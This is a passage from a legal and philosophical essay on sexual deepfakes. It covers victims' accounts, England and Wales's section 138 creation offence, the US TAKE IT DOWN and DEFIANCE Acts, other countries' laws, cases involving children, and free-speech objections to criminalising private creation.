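Most of this resembles what earlier researchers heard from people whose real intimate recordings had leaked. The main difference was that victims of fakes felt they had to prove the images weren't real. A woman called Stella dreaded explaining herself to a male police officer and couldn't see how he could tell the images were fake. The man responsible had sent them to her, insisted they showed her, and said nobody else would know whether they did. Others said it would be their word against the perpetrator's.

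Nobody has established whether fakes hurt people more or less than leaked recordings do. Flynn and colleagues compared their interviews with existing research on image abuse and didn't interview a separate group whose real recordings had leaked. Interviews with twenty-five people recruited from a panel can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how common or severe they are. Larger studies often don't help. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a 2025 review, points out that they tend to count fakes together with other forms of abuse. In a follow-up to their study of labels, Kugler and Pace found that people judged fake pornography to be as harmful as leaked real pornography, but these were the public's estimates of harm.

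The losses can be concrete. George cites a thesis on 58 survivors of sexual deepfakes, all of whom had removed or censored their online presence. One of them, Lia, lost her job after her employer saw the video, even though it was fake.

The perpetrators whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed often seemed to have thought little about the person in the picture. One called it banter and assumed nobody would get hurt. Another said that he and his friends hadn't really cared, because they didn't expect it to get back to her. Perpetrators may play down their motives to an interviewer, but if these accounts are honest, they don't fit Rini and Cohen's picture of makers who want power over a particular woman. They also don't excuse the makers, who still lacked permission even if they never considered whether they needed it.

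Taylor, one of the victims, was in a situation very close to Räsänen's puzzle. Someone had put sexual deepfakes of her on a fake OnlyFans page. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side hustle. He doesn't seem to have been shocked. Taylor worried about her career, since other people might believe the page was real and be less relaxed about it. If everyone saw OnlyFans as her manager apparently did, she could stop worrying about her career, but someone would still have set up a sexual business in her name without asking her.

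## How England and Wales made creation an offence

If someone in England had made sexual deepfakes of Taylor in 2025 and put them on a fake OnlyFans page, sharing them would have been a crime but making them would not. Since 6 February 2026, making them has also been a crime, even if the maker never shows them to anyone. The new offence depends on whether the person depicted consented, a test that English law took several years to adopt.

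### Why the law first stopped at sharing

In 2019 the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, to review intimate image offences. Those offences applied only to people who wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause humiliation, alarm or distress. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a summary of its final report, recommends a basic offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive.

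The Commission thought the rules on sharing should cover original, altered and invented images alike, including deepfakes and nudified photos. But it recommended against making it an offence to "simply" make an intimate image without consent, or to possess one. The legal blog post *Sexting* (2022) reproduces its recommendations.

Allen (2022), in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*, sets out and criticizes the Commission's reasons for opposing an offence of making these images. The Commission accepted that making such an image violates the depicted person's sexual autonomy, but it thought that the serious harm comes when somebody shares the image, and that a person who doesn't know the image exists suffers little or no harm. It therefore concluded that an offence of making would restrict the maker's freedom of expression too much for the harm it prevented.

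The Law Commission's case against a making offence can't rest only on the victim not knowing about the image. If a landlord films a woman with a hidden camera, she may not know either, yet the Commission wanted that to be a crime. It thought that taking a picture violates privacy more tangibly than making one, and violates sexual autonomy whether or not the person finds out. Its case therefore also depends on the difference between recording someone's body and fabricating an image of it.

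Allen also sees an inconsistency in the Commission's recommendation that prosecutors shouldn't have to prove actual harm, from which she infers that the wrong must lie in the act itself. That doesn't quite follow. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a speeding driver hurt anyone, but we have speed limits because speeding tends to hurt people. The Commission could consistently say that sharing tends to cause serious harm and making doesn't. Allen is more persuasive on freedom of expression. She points out that fear of such images also drives women offline, and thinks the Commission gave too little weight to the speech this prevents.

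Parliament followed the Commission and created new sharing offences in the Online Safety Act 2023. The offences took effect on 31 January 2024, according to the College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*. They cover images that only appear to be photographs, and carry up to two years in prison if the person wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause distress. But a man could still legally make a fake of a relative or a celebrity for his own sexual gratification if he didn't distribute it, as Ward (2025) complained in *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

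### The "new voyeurism"

McGlynn and Toparlak (2025), in *The ‘new voyeurism’*, argue that lawmakers had concentrated on distribution and neglected the root of the problem, which is people making these images and asking for them. They compare making a deepfake with voyeurism. In most countries, a man who secretly films his neighbour undressing commits an offence even if he shows nobody and she never finds out. McGlynn and Toparlak regard making a deepfake as a new way of taking such a picture, and an easier one because the maker doesn't have to be near her. They had developed this comparison in their expert opinion the year before.

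The comparison with voyeurism only partly works. A voyeur who films his neighbour records her body, whereas a stranger who makes a sexual image from a woman's holiday photo has seen only what she showed everyone. The English voyeurism offence also requires a private act in a place where people can expect privacy, and the stranger has recorded no such act. But voyeurism is a good counterexample to the claim that a sexual image can't justify a criminal offence until somebody shares it or the victim learns of it. Justifying an offence of creating synthetic images requires the further claim that a woman is entitled to decide whether a sexual picture of her exists, however it is made.

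McGlynn and Toparlak also make arguments that don't depend on the comparison. A woman who learns that a man has made a fake of her has to live with the possibility that he will share it, so they write that "the image is the threat". The fake can also spoil the source photo for her. One victim said that looking at a picture she had once treasured now felt like looking at "the picture of an assault".

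McGlynn and Toparlak also expect a creation offence to change behaviour, partly by making it clear to companies that deepfake sites and nudification apps have no lawful purpose. After the British government proposed an offence in April 2024, the largest deepfake pornography site and a nudification app blocked visitors from the UK, though no law had yet passed. They also cite a survey of people who admitted to image-based abuse, most of whom said criminal penalties would have been the best deterrent. This is weaker evidence, because people are not very good at saying what would have stopped them.

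### From motive to consent

According to McGlynn and Toparlak, the offence that the Conservative government proposed in 2024 would have required prosecutors to prove that the image's maker intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or wanted sexual gratification. They objected that this left room for defences based on humour or art. The government dropped the plan when it called a general election that summer.

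Baroness Owen, a member of the House of Lords, then proposed a bill based on consent alone. The New Statesman (2025) reported that the government didn't back it, on the grounds that it was incompatible with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Requiring proof of motive would have avoided this difficulty by exempting people who made such images for other reasons.

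In January 2025 the new Labour government announced its own offence, again with a motive requirement. Ward pointed out that a defendant could say he made the image as a hobby or as art, and that this would be hard to disprove. Ministers also refused at first to cover people who ask others to make images, but changed their minds later that month. During the debates some speakers suggested that no crime took place until somebody saw, shared or knew about the image. Durham University's *Reforming criminal laws on deepfakes and image-based sexual abuse* quotes Lord Browne of Ladyton, who responded by reading out McGlynn's evidence that creation without consent is itself a significant cause of the harm.

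Parliament finally passed an offence with no motive requirement, as section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act became law that summer, but the government didn't bring section 138 into force right away. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that critics accused ministers of acting too slowly and that the Grok controversy prompted them to act. A minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* on 15 January, and the offence took effect three weeks later.

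### What the prosecution has to prove

Section 138 adds the new offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A person commits the offence of creation if three things are true:

1. He intentionally creates a purported intimate image of another person.
2. That person doesn't consent to its creation.
3. He doesn't reasonably believe that the person consents.

A purported intimate image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, but it cannot be only a real photograph or film of them. The person must appear to be an adult, whatever their actual age, and to be in an "intimate state". Separate laws cover images that appear to show children.

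The prosecution doesn't have to prove why the defendant made the image, that he showed it to anyone, or that it hurt the person depicted. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague, looks at it once and deletes it has committed the offence, and so has someone who makes one as a joke. Making Öhman's sealed video would also be a crime, although the video is designed so that nobody could ever find it.

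The offence covers only intentional creation. A man who makes a sexual image of an invented woman who happens to look like a real nurse has therefore probably not committed it, because he didn't intend to create an image of the nurse.

Consent can be specific or general, as long as it covers the act, so a studio with a performer's general permission does not need to ask her about each image. A platform's broad terms of service are unlikely to count as a user's consent to a stranger making a nude picture of them.

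A maker who wrongly but reasonably believes that the woman has agreed isn't guilty, although he may still have wronged her. In judging whether his belief was reasonable, a court considers all the circumstances, including anything he did to find out. Dougherty similarly argues that people sometimes have to make inquiries before relying on someone's consent. Unlike Dougherty's theory, the law treats the woman's consent and the maker's evidence for it as separate questions, so he commits no offence if she has agreed but he goes ahead without checking.

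The defendant can also escape conviction by proving that he had a reasonable excuse. Section 138 gives no examples. For its own proposed offence of taking and sharing, the Law Commission suggested excuses such as preventing crime, genuine scientific or educational work, and the public interest. Someone testing an image generator's safeguards might rely on the scientific excuse, though he could usually run the test with a consenting volunteer. The government must publish a review of the defence within two years of the offence taking effect.

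Magistrates try these cases without a jury. The maximum sentence is currently six months in prison, a fine, or both, and a court can also take away the image and the phone or laptop that holds it. Unlike the sharing offences, the creation offence does not have a more serious version for people with worse motives.

Prosecutors normally have six months from the date of an offence to bring a case to a magistrates' court. For this offence, they have six months from the day they have enough evidence, but no more than three years after the image was made. If a man made a fake in March 2026 and prosecutors got the evidence in June 2027, they would have until December 2027. If the evidence emerged in June 2029, nobody could prosecute him for making it, which is a gap in the law because people often don't know that such images of them exist.

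### A face-swap, a bikini and a drawing

Suppose a man puts the graduate's face on a photograph of a naked performer. The result looks like a photograph of her, naked and apparently an adult, but it isn't simply a photograph of her. He is guilty if he made it on purpose, without her consent and without good reason to think she had consented. Writing "AI-generated" across the top probably wouldn't help him, because the picture would still look like a photograph.

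Section 138 protects the performer in a face-swap much less well than the woman whose face is added, although Allen describes face-swaps as violating both women. The offence covers a person only if the image appears to be of that person, and once the performer's face has been replaced, the image may not appear to be of her. A recognizable tattoo might make a difference.

Altering a clothed photo to show a bikini is harder to classify. Section 138 takes its definition of an intimate state from the sharing offences, which put the Law Commission's recommendations into law. The Commission's definition includes breasts, buttocks and genitals that are bare or covered only by underwear, and anyone as exposed as they would be in underwear. Most bikinis cover about as much as underwear. But the Commission wanted to exclude anything ordinarily seen on a public street, and the government's 2024 proposal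 had a wider exception for anything ordinarily seen in public. Bikinis are common on beaches but not on most high streets, so a court's answer could depend on which setting it uses for comparison.

A prosecutor would have a better case if the software had made the bikini transparent or put the woman in a sexual pose, since the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent* treats sexual images as intimate in their own right. If the bikini and pose are ordinary, the law may not give her the protection many people think she should have.

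A pencil sketch of the graduate naked isn't a purported intimate image, however explicit it is and however much she hates it, because it doesn't look like a photograph. The same goes for a crude cartoon, even if software drew it. But the definition doesn't mention computers, so the painter with the photorealistic nude in his cupboard seems to commit the offence. Kirkpatrick's distinction between depiction and simulation makes no difference here, because the definition depends on how the finished image looks.

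### Edits that reveal nothing new

Under section 138, editing a real photograph of someone doesn't count as creating a purported intimate image if the edit adds no intimate detail or act and no other person.

For example, a woman gives her boyfriend a nude photo of herself, and he brightens it, crops it and smooths her skin. He has made a new image of her naked, but it shows nothing that the original didn't, so the exclusion applies. It doesn't apply if he edits another man into the photo, or if he starts with a photo of her in underwear and removes the underwear.

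Because of the exclusion, the offence does not cover routine retouching, and the taking and sharing of real intimate photos is left to other laws. The statute is also narrower than Benn's theory, which requires consent even for adding a filter to a nude photograph. Under section 138, the boyfriend could add the filter without the woman's consent. He could also change the photograph's setting from a bedroom to a church, which she might object to much more.

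### Asking someone else to make the image

Section 138 makes it a separate offence to ask someone else to make a fake. This applies even if nobody produces the image, and wherever in the world the person asked is. Posting a woman's photo on a forum with an open invitation to make a fake counts as a request, and so does accepting someone's offer to make one. If another user has already asked for the image, a person who joins in to specify a pose also commits an offence.

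The relevant consent is consent to the request, and consent to a request directed at one person doesn't cover a request to the public. For example, if a woman agrees to her boyfriend asking a particular artist for a synthetic nude of her, he doesn't have her consent to ask a forum with ten thousand members.

The law is less clear about a man who types a request into a chatbot that refuses it. Section 138 refers to requests that are directed or available to persons, and a chatbot isn't a person. If the chatbot had produced the image, he would presumably have created it, using software as his tool. When Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced that the law was coming into force, she told Parliament that it would apply to people who "create – or seek to create" such content, including on X. A request posted publicly on X is at least available to other people, but a private prompt may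 not be.

### Enforcement and overreach

Ten months is too short to judge the offence by its prosecutions, particularly when a case can begin up to three years after the image was made. There are also reasons to expect few prosecutions. The Law Commission says police recorded at least 28,201 reports of people disclosing private sexual images between April 2015 and December 2021. Victims of disclosure have a fair chance of hearing about it, but if a man makes an image and keeps it to himself, the woman shown is unlikely to find out and report it. Even the cases that victims know about seldom reach the police. The National Police Chiefs' Council calls this kind of abuse "vastly under-reported" in *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*.

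McGlynn and Toparlak accept that makers are hard to identify and may live abroad, and that the police will get involved only if the image comes to light. They reply that many offences are hard to enforce and that this one also has symbolic value. That is fair, but it means most of the benefit has to come from deterrence and from pressure on companies. The pressure on companies may matter more. Wiggin reports that the government also decided to make creation a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, which obliges platforms to take proactive steps against the content.

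Other critics think the law does too little. Queen Mary University of London's *Deepfakes and the law* called for offences of possessing these images and of producing the tools used to make them. Section 138 still doesn't cover possession, so someone who keeps a fake they never asked for doesn't break it.

The opposite worry is that the law punishes too much. FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws*, an article by a criminologist on the site of a Canadian privacy association, endorses the Centre for Free Expression's concern about criminalizing sexual fantasy. Although the article isn't about section 138, its objection applies with some force because the offence requires no motive, audience or harm. For example, an eighteen-year-old who tries out an app on a classmate's photo commits the offence even if they delete the result immediately.

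McGlynn and Toparlak note that most countries have guidance against prosecuting young people too readily. Guidance is a weaker protection than a limit in the statute because it depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. But the motive requirement would have been a poor limit, because it would have excused people who made fakes as a joke, as perpetrators often say they did, and done little to protect a curious teenager with a sexual interest in a classmate. The low maximum sentence and the exclusion of drawings are better answers to the charge of overreach. A satirist who makes a realistic nude of a politician still has to prove a reasonable excuse, and it is not yet clear how generously the courts will interpret that defence.

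### Offences against tools

*Purported intimate image generators*, a later amendment to the Sexual Offences Act, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, gives police forces non-statutory guidance on this and the related provisions, which it describes as covering nudification tools.

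These offences apply before there is a depicted person who could agree or refuse. When a developer builds a nudification app, no user has uploaded a photo yet. The reason for stopping the developer therefore has to be what people will probably do with the app. A few customers might want pictures of themselves, and the ban makes that harder for them in order to protect everyone else. Mahr, who complained that lawyers treat each image as one person's violation of another's rights, would presumably see this as progress.

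Much will depend on the words "for use as". An app that advertises that it can undress women is clearly covered, and an ordinary photo editor that a patient user could misuse is probably not. A general image generator is harder to classify, especially if its operator knows many customers use it to undress people and does nothing about it.

### Ordinary photos, reposted to degrade

On 2 December 2026 the government began to consider the abuse of images that may be neither intimate nor fake. The Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) asks about people who repost ordinary photos of women from social media with sexualized or degrading comments. It also mentions photos uploaded to websites to humiliate the women in them, AI-altered pictures posted with derogatory remarks, and footage from smart glasses.

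Section 138 doesn't apply when a stranger reposts a woman's unaltered photo, because he has created no image of her. She may have published the photo herself and be content for strangers to see it. She objects to how he uses it, and often to the words he puts beside it. A graduate may have to tolerate a joke about her cap, but she may reasonably feel that she shouldn't have to tolerate a thread of strangers describing what they would like to do to her. But a law against the thread would restrict what people may say about a real photograph, which raises a more direct problem of free expression than a law against making fake ones.

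Janaya Walker of the End Violence Against Women Coalition welcomed the call for evidence and asked the government to consider civil remedies and tighter regulation of platforms as well as criminal law. The call is open for eight weeks, and ministers have not yet said whether they want a new offence.

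## How other legal systems define the wrong

A man in London who makes a fake nude of a woman without her consent now commits an offence, even if he looks at it once and deletes it. He would also commit one in Florida or the Netherlands, but not under the main US federal law on such images, which criminalises publishing them. Other lawmakers have required consent for keeping an image, or for any use of a person's likeness.

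### Publication in American federal law

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online. It has one offence for authentic images and another for "digital forgeries", its term for realistic synthetic intimate images of identifiable people. When the person in the image is an adult, the two offences share three elements:

- The person did not voluntarily expose what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting.
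- What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause the person psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

The offences differ in one further element. If the image is authentic, it must have been obtained or created in circumstances where the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If it is a forgery, the publisher must have published it without that person's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide for legislators, sets out the elements in the same way. It adds that "public concern" appears to refer to a concept from First Amendment free-speech law.

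Congress had a good reason to make this substitution, because an offence that required an expectation of privacy wouldn't protect someone like the graduate, who published her photo herself.

The Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud and coercion. Posting a holiday photo does not affirmatively authorize a nude made from it. The Act also provides that agreeing to an image's creation doesn't establish consent to its publication. If a woman lets her boyfriend make a synthetic nude of her, he still needs her permission to post it.

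Requiring harm makes the offence narrower than a rule based on consent alone. If a man posts a fake on an obscure forum for his own pleasure, and it never affects the woman in it, prosecutors may struggle to prove that he intended or caused harm. But they don't need to prove intent if she was harmed. Stall welcomes this rule because defendants in earlier cases about real images had successfully argued that they meant no harm.

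### Exposing something that never happened

The Act doesn't define "voluntarily exposed". The phrase makes sense for authentic images. A woman who sells a film of herself has chosen to show the public what the film depicts, so someone who reposts it may infringe her copyright but doesn't commit this offence. Its meaning is less clear for a fake, since nobody can expose a scene that never took place.

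"What is depicted" most naturally means the particular scene in the image. The graduate never posed naked, so she never exposed that scene, and the element is easy to prove. On this reading, the phrase matters only in unusual cases, such as Kirkpatrick's example of a re-enacted scene. The actor had performed the original scene and released it commercially, so a defendant could argue that the actor had already exposed exactly what the forgery shows.

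A defence lawyer might argue instead that the image depicts the woman's naked body, and that a performer on OnlyFans has exposed her body in a commercial setting. If that argument succeeded, people could publish fakes of her in scenes she would never have agreed to perform. This would be a bad result, because someone who sells some sexual pictures of herself doesn't give up the right to decide about other pictures. But the wording doesn't clearly rule out the argument, and Congress could have avoided the problem by leaving this element out of the forgery offence.

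The phrase can't refer to the source photo, because most people have shown their faces in public and the offence would then protect hardly anyone.

### Prosecutions and takedowns

Publishing a real or forged intimate image of an adult carries up to two years in prison. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximum, but threatening to publish a forgery carries a maximum of 18 months. The Act gives no reason for the difference, and a woman threatened with a forgery may be just as frightened.

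The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, was sentenced to 15 years in September 2026, according to Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his case is a poor guide to the sentence for publishing a fake alone. Cole notes that Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes. In June 2026 the federal government also seized domains that carried forged nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

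Most victims will probably find the Act's removal rules more useful, which platforms had to implement by May 2026. The depicted person, or someone she authorizes, sends the platform a signed request briefly stating her good-faith belief that the image isn't consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces these rules.

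Cole reports that advocates of online speech worry about misuse and censorship, and the incentives give them some reason to. A platform isn't liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith but may face penalties for ignoring a valid request, so a cautious company will remove pictures it should have left alone. However, a platform can restore a lawful picture later, whereas nobody can recall a fake nude once enough people have saved it.

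### The DEFIANCE Act

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, would let people sue anyone who disclosed a forged intimate image of them, made or possessed one intending to disclose it, or asked for one and received it. The plaintiff would have to show that she hadn't consented and that the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it.

She could also sue a maker who never intended to show the image to anyone, but only if she also proved that he knew or recklessly disregarded that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. The bill therefore gives no remedy for a wrong that neither causes harm nor is likely to. It would probably not cover Öhman's sealed video, since nobody could ever discover it. It is more likely to cover an ordinary file on a laptop, which could leak, but a court would have to decide whether that risk counts as likely harm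 from making the image itself.

The DEFIANCE Act would also cover labels, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't mention. Under that earlier Act, a forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic image when a reasonable person views it "as a whole", so a publisher might argue that a picture with "AI-generated" written across it doesn't qualify. The bill would rule out that argument by treating a realistic image as a forgery whatever its label or context implies.

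A successful claimant could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. A court could let her sue under a pseudonym and order the defendant to delete the image. She would have ten years to sue from the time she reasonably discovered the violation, which helps because victims often learn of it late.

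The House of Representatives hadn't voted on the bill by 17 November 2026, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to ask for a vote. She said more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page, warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before its December break.

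### Sharing and selling tools in the European Union

A European Union directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and threatening to share them. Member states have until June 2027 to do so, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a comparison of national laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The directive covers people who make such material only if they then make it accessible to the public and this is likely to cause the depicted person serious harm.

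The directive's test of likely harm falls between the American and English rules. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a woman lost her job or that the man wanted her to, but they do have to prove more than her lack of consent. The requirement that the image be accessible to the public may leave a more serious gap. A man who sends a fake only to his victim's father may hurt her more than one who posts it on a forum she has never heard of. Because the directive sets only a minimum, member states can also criminalize sending a fake privately.

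The AI Act, Europe's law on AI systems, at first dealt with these images only through labelling. Christiansen's master's thesis, *To what extent are the transparency obligations of Art. 50(2) and (4)* (2026), examines the labelling duties that began to apply in August 2026. She concludes that they can't protect people from sexual deepfakes and that legislators never meant them to. She argues that the images violate privacy because they infringe a person's integrity, identity and autonomy, and that a label doesn't remedy that.

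Christiansen welcomes the planned prohibition of AI systems designed to generate synthetic intimate images. In early December 2026, Vergnolle said it was taking effect that week. The ban targets the supply of tools, so it can prevent images from being made, whereas a sharing offence applies only after the harm is done. It does not criminalise everyone who makes such images privately, which remains a matter for national law.

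### Making, keeping and watching

South Korea has some of the most severe laws. According to Bailie, creating a sexually explicit deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three. The creation offence covers images made against the depicted person's will.

Punishing viewers makes sense if they create the demand for these images. But viewers are much less able than makers to know whether the person depicted agreed. A maker can ask her, while someone who opens a video may not know that it is synthetic, or may reasonably think that a performer licensed it. A fair viewing offence therefore has to depend partly on what the viewer knew, especially when the maximum sentence is three years.

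The Netherlands punishes making or possessing a sexual image of a person without that person's knowledge or consent with up to one year in prison, and distributing one with up to two. Bailie explains that a distributor can be guilty if he knew, or should have known, that the image was made without consent, and also if he is aware that publication would be harmful. Under the first test, the original lack of consent still matters when someone else shares the image, so a man who passes on a fake he received from a friend can be guilty even though he didn't make it.

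In 2023 an Amsterdam court convicted a man over a sexual deepfake of a television presenter. Dutch prosecutors didn't need a special law for digital forgeries, because a general offence about sexual images of a person can cover synthetic ones.

In the United States, Florida law goes further than federal law. Anyone who wilfully generates an altered sexual depiction of an identifiable person without consent, or solicits one, faces up to five years in prison, more than twice the federal maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult. Possession is an offence in Florida only if the person intends to promote the image maliciously. Texas also criminalises production, but the maximum sentence is one year.

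New South Wales has two offences, each with a three-year maximum sentence. One covers altering a real person's image or audio to make it intimate. The other covers creating intimate material of a simulated person without the consent of the real person it is "meant to represent", in Bailie's words. The second offence requires no source photo, so it covers intimate images that a man makes by typing an actress's name into an image generator. It seems to leave out accidental lookalikes, as the English offence probably does. The inclusion of audio is unusual. A fake recording of a woman's voice during sex doesn't show her body, but she might well think it as bad as a picture.

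### Licensing a likeness

Denmark has tried a more general approach. Bailie reports that it has prepared copyright amendments to give people more control over their voices and images in AI-generated deepfakes. The amendments were still a proposal in late August 2026, and people disagreed about whether copyright was the right framework and whether the new rights were needed.

Ordinary copyright would be little help to the graduate because it normally belongs to the photographer. If a friend took her graduation photo, only the friend could object to a stranger's use of it. The Danish proposal would instead give rights to the person whose likeness appears. Consent would then work like a licence, permitting particular uses of a face or voice.

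The US Senate Judiciary Committee approved a similar bill in June 2026. It would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

This model has the advantage of not requiring proof that an image is shameful, sexual or harmful, so it could cover a fake of a woman playing the piano as well as a fake nude. It comes closer than any of the criminal offences to Kirkpatrick's idea that people have authority over their own likeness.

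One objection to the copyright approach is that it treats a sexual wrong as a property matter. Copyright law mostly exists to let people control and sell what they create. If a stranger makes a nude of the graduate, her natural complaint under this approach is that he used something of hers without a licence. She would have the same complaint against a toothpaste company that used her face in an advertisement without permission. Money is a sensible remedy for the advertisement, since she might have sold permission for it. She would probably not have sold permission for the nude at any price, and a payment afterwards may feel like a fee for its use. Another objection is that people may sign away broad rights to their likenesses. An aspiring actress who needs work, for example, is in a weak position to refuse a studio contract that demands those rights.

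The objection is strongest if a likeness right is the only remedy, but a country can punish sexual fakes as a crime and also give people a broader civil right over their faces. Lawmakers can also forbid people to transfer that right permanently, which makes it more like control over one's body than ownership of a house.

Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, proposes a similar right, "the right not to be generated", without basing it on property. He argues that the wrong happens when a system turns a real person's likeness into a sexual fabrication, and that distribution makes the injury worse. He wants image systems to refuse edits of real people by default, because the usual remedy begins only after a victim has discovered an image and asked a platform to remove it. Unlike a licence or a takedown request, this default would protect people who never learn that someone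 tried to make an image of them. He would also extend the right to cloned voices and fake videos of crimes.

### Images of children

Because children can't validly consent to sexual images of themselves, the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves consent out of its offences involving minors. Prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. They don't have to prove that the publication caused harm or that the child had an expectation of privacy. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The Act leaves images that count as child pornography to other federal laws.

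Someone who alters a photo of a real child to make it sexually explicit can go to prison without publishing the result. The US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026) reports that a man in Utah received 60 months for possessing digitally altered abuse material. KSL's *Southern Utah man given 5 years for using AI* says he used AI to make photos of children explicit. The original photos may have been innocent, but each altered image was still of a particular child.

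Wholly invented children raise a different constitutional question. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, was charged with using an image generator to produce realistic sexual images of children, distributing them, sending them to a minor and possessing them. The government accepted that the images neither depicted an actual child nor could be linked to one. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States v. Anderegg*, explained that three Supreme Court decisions left the court no choice:

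- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material in one's own home.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allows governments to ban even home possession of abuse images that depict actual children.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected arguments for a ban on virtual images much like those the government made against Anderegg.

PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes that the decision was unanimous and concerns only images that don't depict a particular child, so it does not protect someone who nudifies a photo of a real girl. The other charges in the case still stand.

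The government charged Anderegg under a law on obscene images. Material is obscene, roughly, if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. This definition doesn't depend on whether the material wrongs the person in it. An invented child cannot be wronged, so a law against such an image needs some other justification, such as the danger that people will use it to groom real children.

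Lee acknowledged "some concerns" about the older decisions now that generated images can look virtually the same as real ones. A police officer who finds a picture may be unable to tell whether the child in it exists. A judge who wrote separately said further guidance from the Supreme Court would help (Mealey's *7th Circuit*, 2026). Calvert also wants the Court to clarify the law (*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, 2026).

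State laws also vary. Stall cites an August 2025 count in which five states and Washington, D.C., didn't include AI or computer-generated images in their statutes on child sexual abuse material.

### Free speech and private creation

*Stanley* is also the best starting point for the objection to punishing adults who make synthetic images of other adults in private. Pictures are expression, and free-speech law protects much crude or offensive expression. If the state can't punish a man for keeping an obscene film in his bedroom, he may ask why it can punish him for making a sexual picture there and showing it to nobody. On this view, he hasn't lied to anyone or harassed anyone, and Florida is punishing him for something very close to a fantasy.

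*Osborne* suggests one reply, because it held that the privacy of the home didn't protect people who possessed images of actual children, since those images involved real victims. The graduate is also a real person, and nobody in Stanley's films had complained. But *Osborne* concerned the abuse of children, and judges may refuse to extend it to an adult whom nobody touched. *Anderegg* doesn't settle the matter, because the images in that case showed no real people and the appeal concerned only possession.

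McGlynn and Toparlak's comparison with voyeurism suggests another reply, since few people think free speech entitles a man to film his neighbour in secret. But a voyeur does something objectionable by pointing a camera into a private room, even before he has a picture, and the maker of a fake does nothing comparable. A supporter of creation offences therefore has to rely on the graduate's claim over her likeness.

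Madung replies by narrowing what the law would forbid. He distinguishes processing a real person's face and body into sexual or incriminating images from inventing characters, drawing generic figures and writing about public figures. Under a narrow offence, a man could still write a rude story about a politician, draw her in a crude cartoon or publish a realistic fake of her giving a speech. He would lose one way of depicting her, which satirists seldom need. Legislators can protect the rare exception by excluding matters of public concern, as Congress did for publication.

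This answers most of the concern about satire, but not the concern about punishing what people do privately at home. *Stanley* protects people even if they contribute nothing to public debate, so it could cover a man who deletes his picture after a minute. Punishing him requires arguing either that he wronged the graduate by making the picture or that such pictures leak often enough to justify a general ban. Both arguments are respectable, but they support a fine or a short sentence much better than they support South Korea's seven years. The DEFIANCE Act is more cautious and creates a civil claim that requires at least likely harm.

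Another objection to banning tools is that a badly drafted ban can affect people who have no interest in undressing anyone. In July 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026) thinks nudification apps and Grok's sexualized edits deserve social shunning, but he calls the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. Even if he is right, a state could still punish someone who uses a tool on a particular woman without her consent. Such an offence has a victim and a definite act, so lawmakers don't have to predict what every user of a program will do.

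### The laws side by side

The penalties below are maximums for the basic offences, and courts often impose much less.

| Law | Object | Act | Role of consent | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, section 138 | Realistic synthetic intimate image of an adult | Creating or requesting it | Offence requires its absence and no reasonable belief in it | 6 months |
| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Authentic intimate image of an adult | Publishing it online, with harm intended or caused | Expectation of privacy appears in its place | 2 years |
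| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Digital forgery of an adult | Publishing it online, with harm intended or caused | Offence requires its absence | 2 years |
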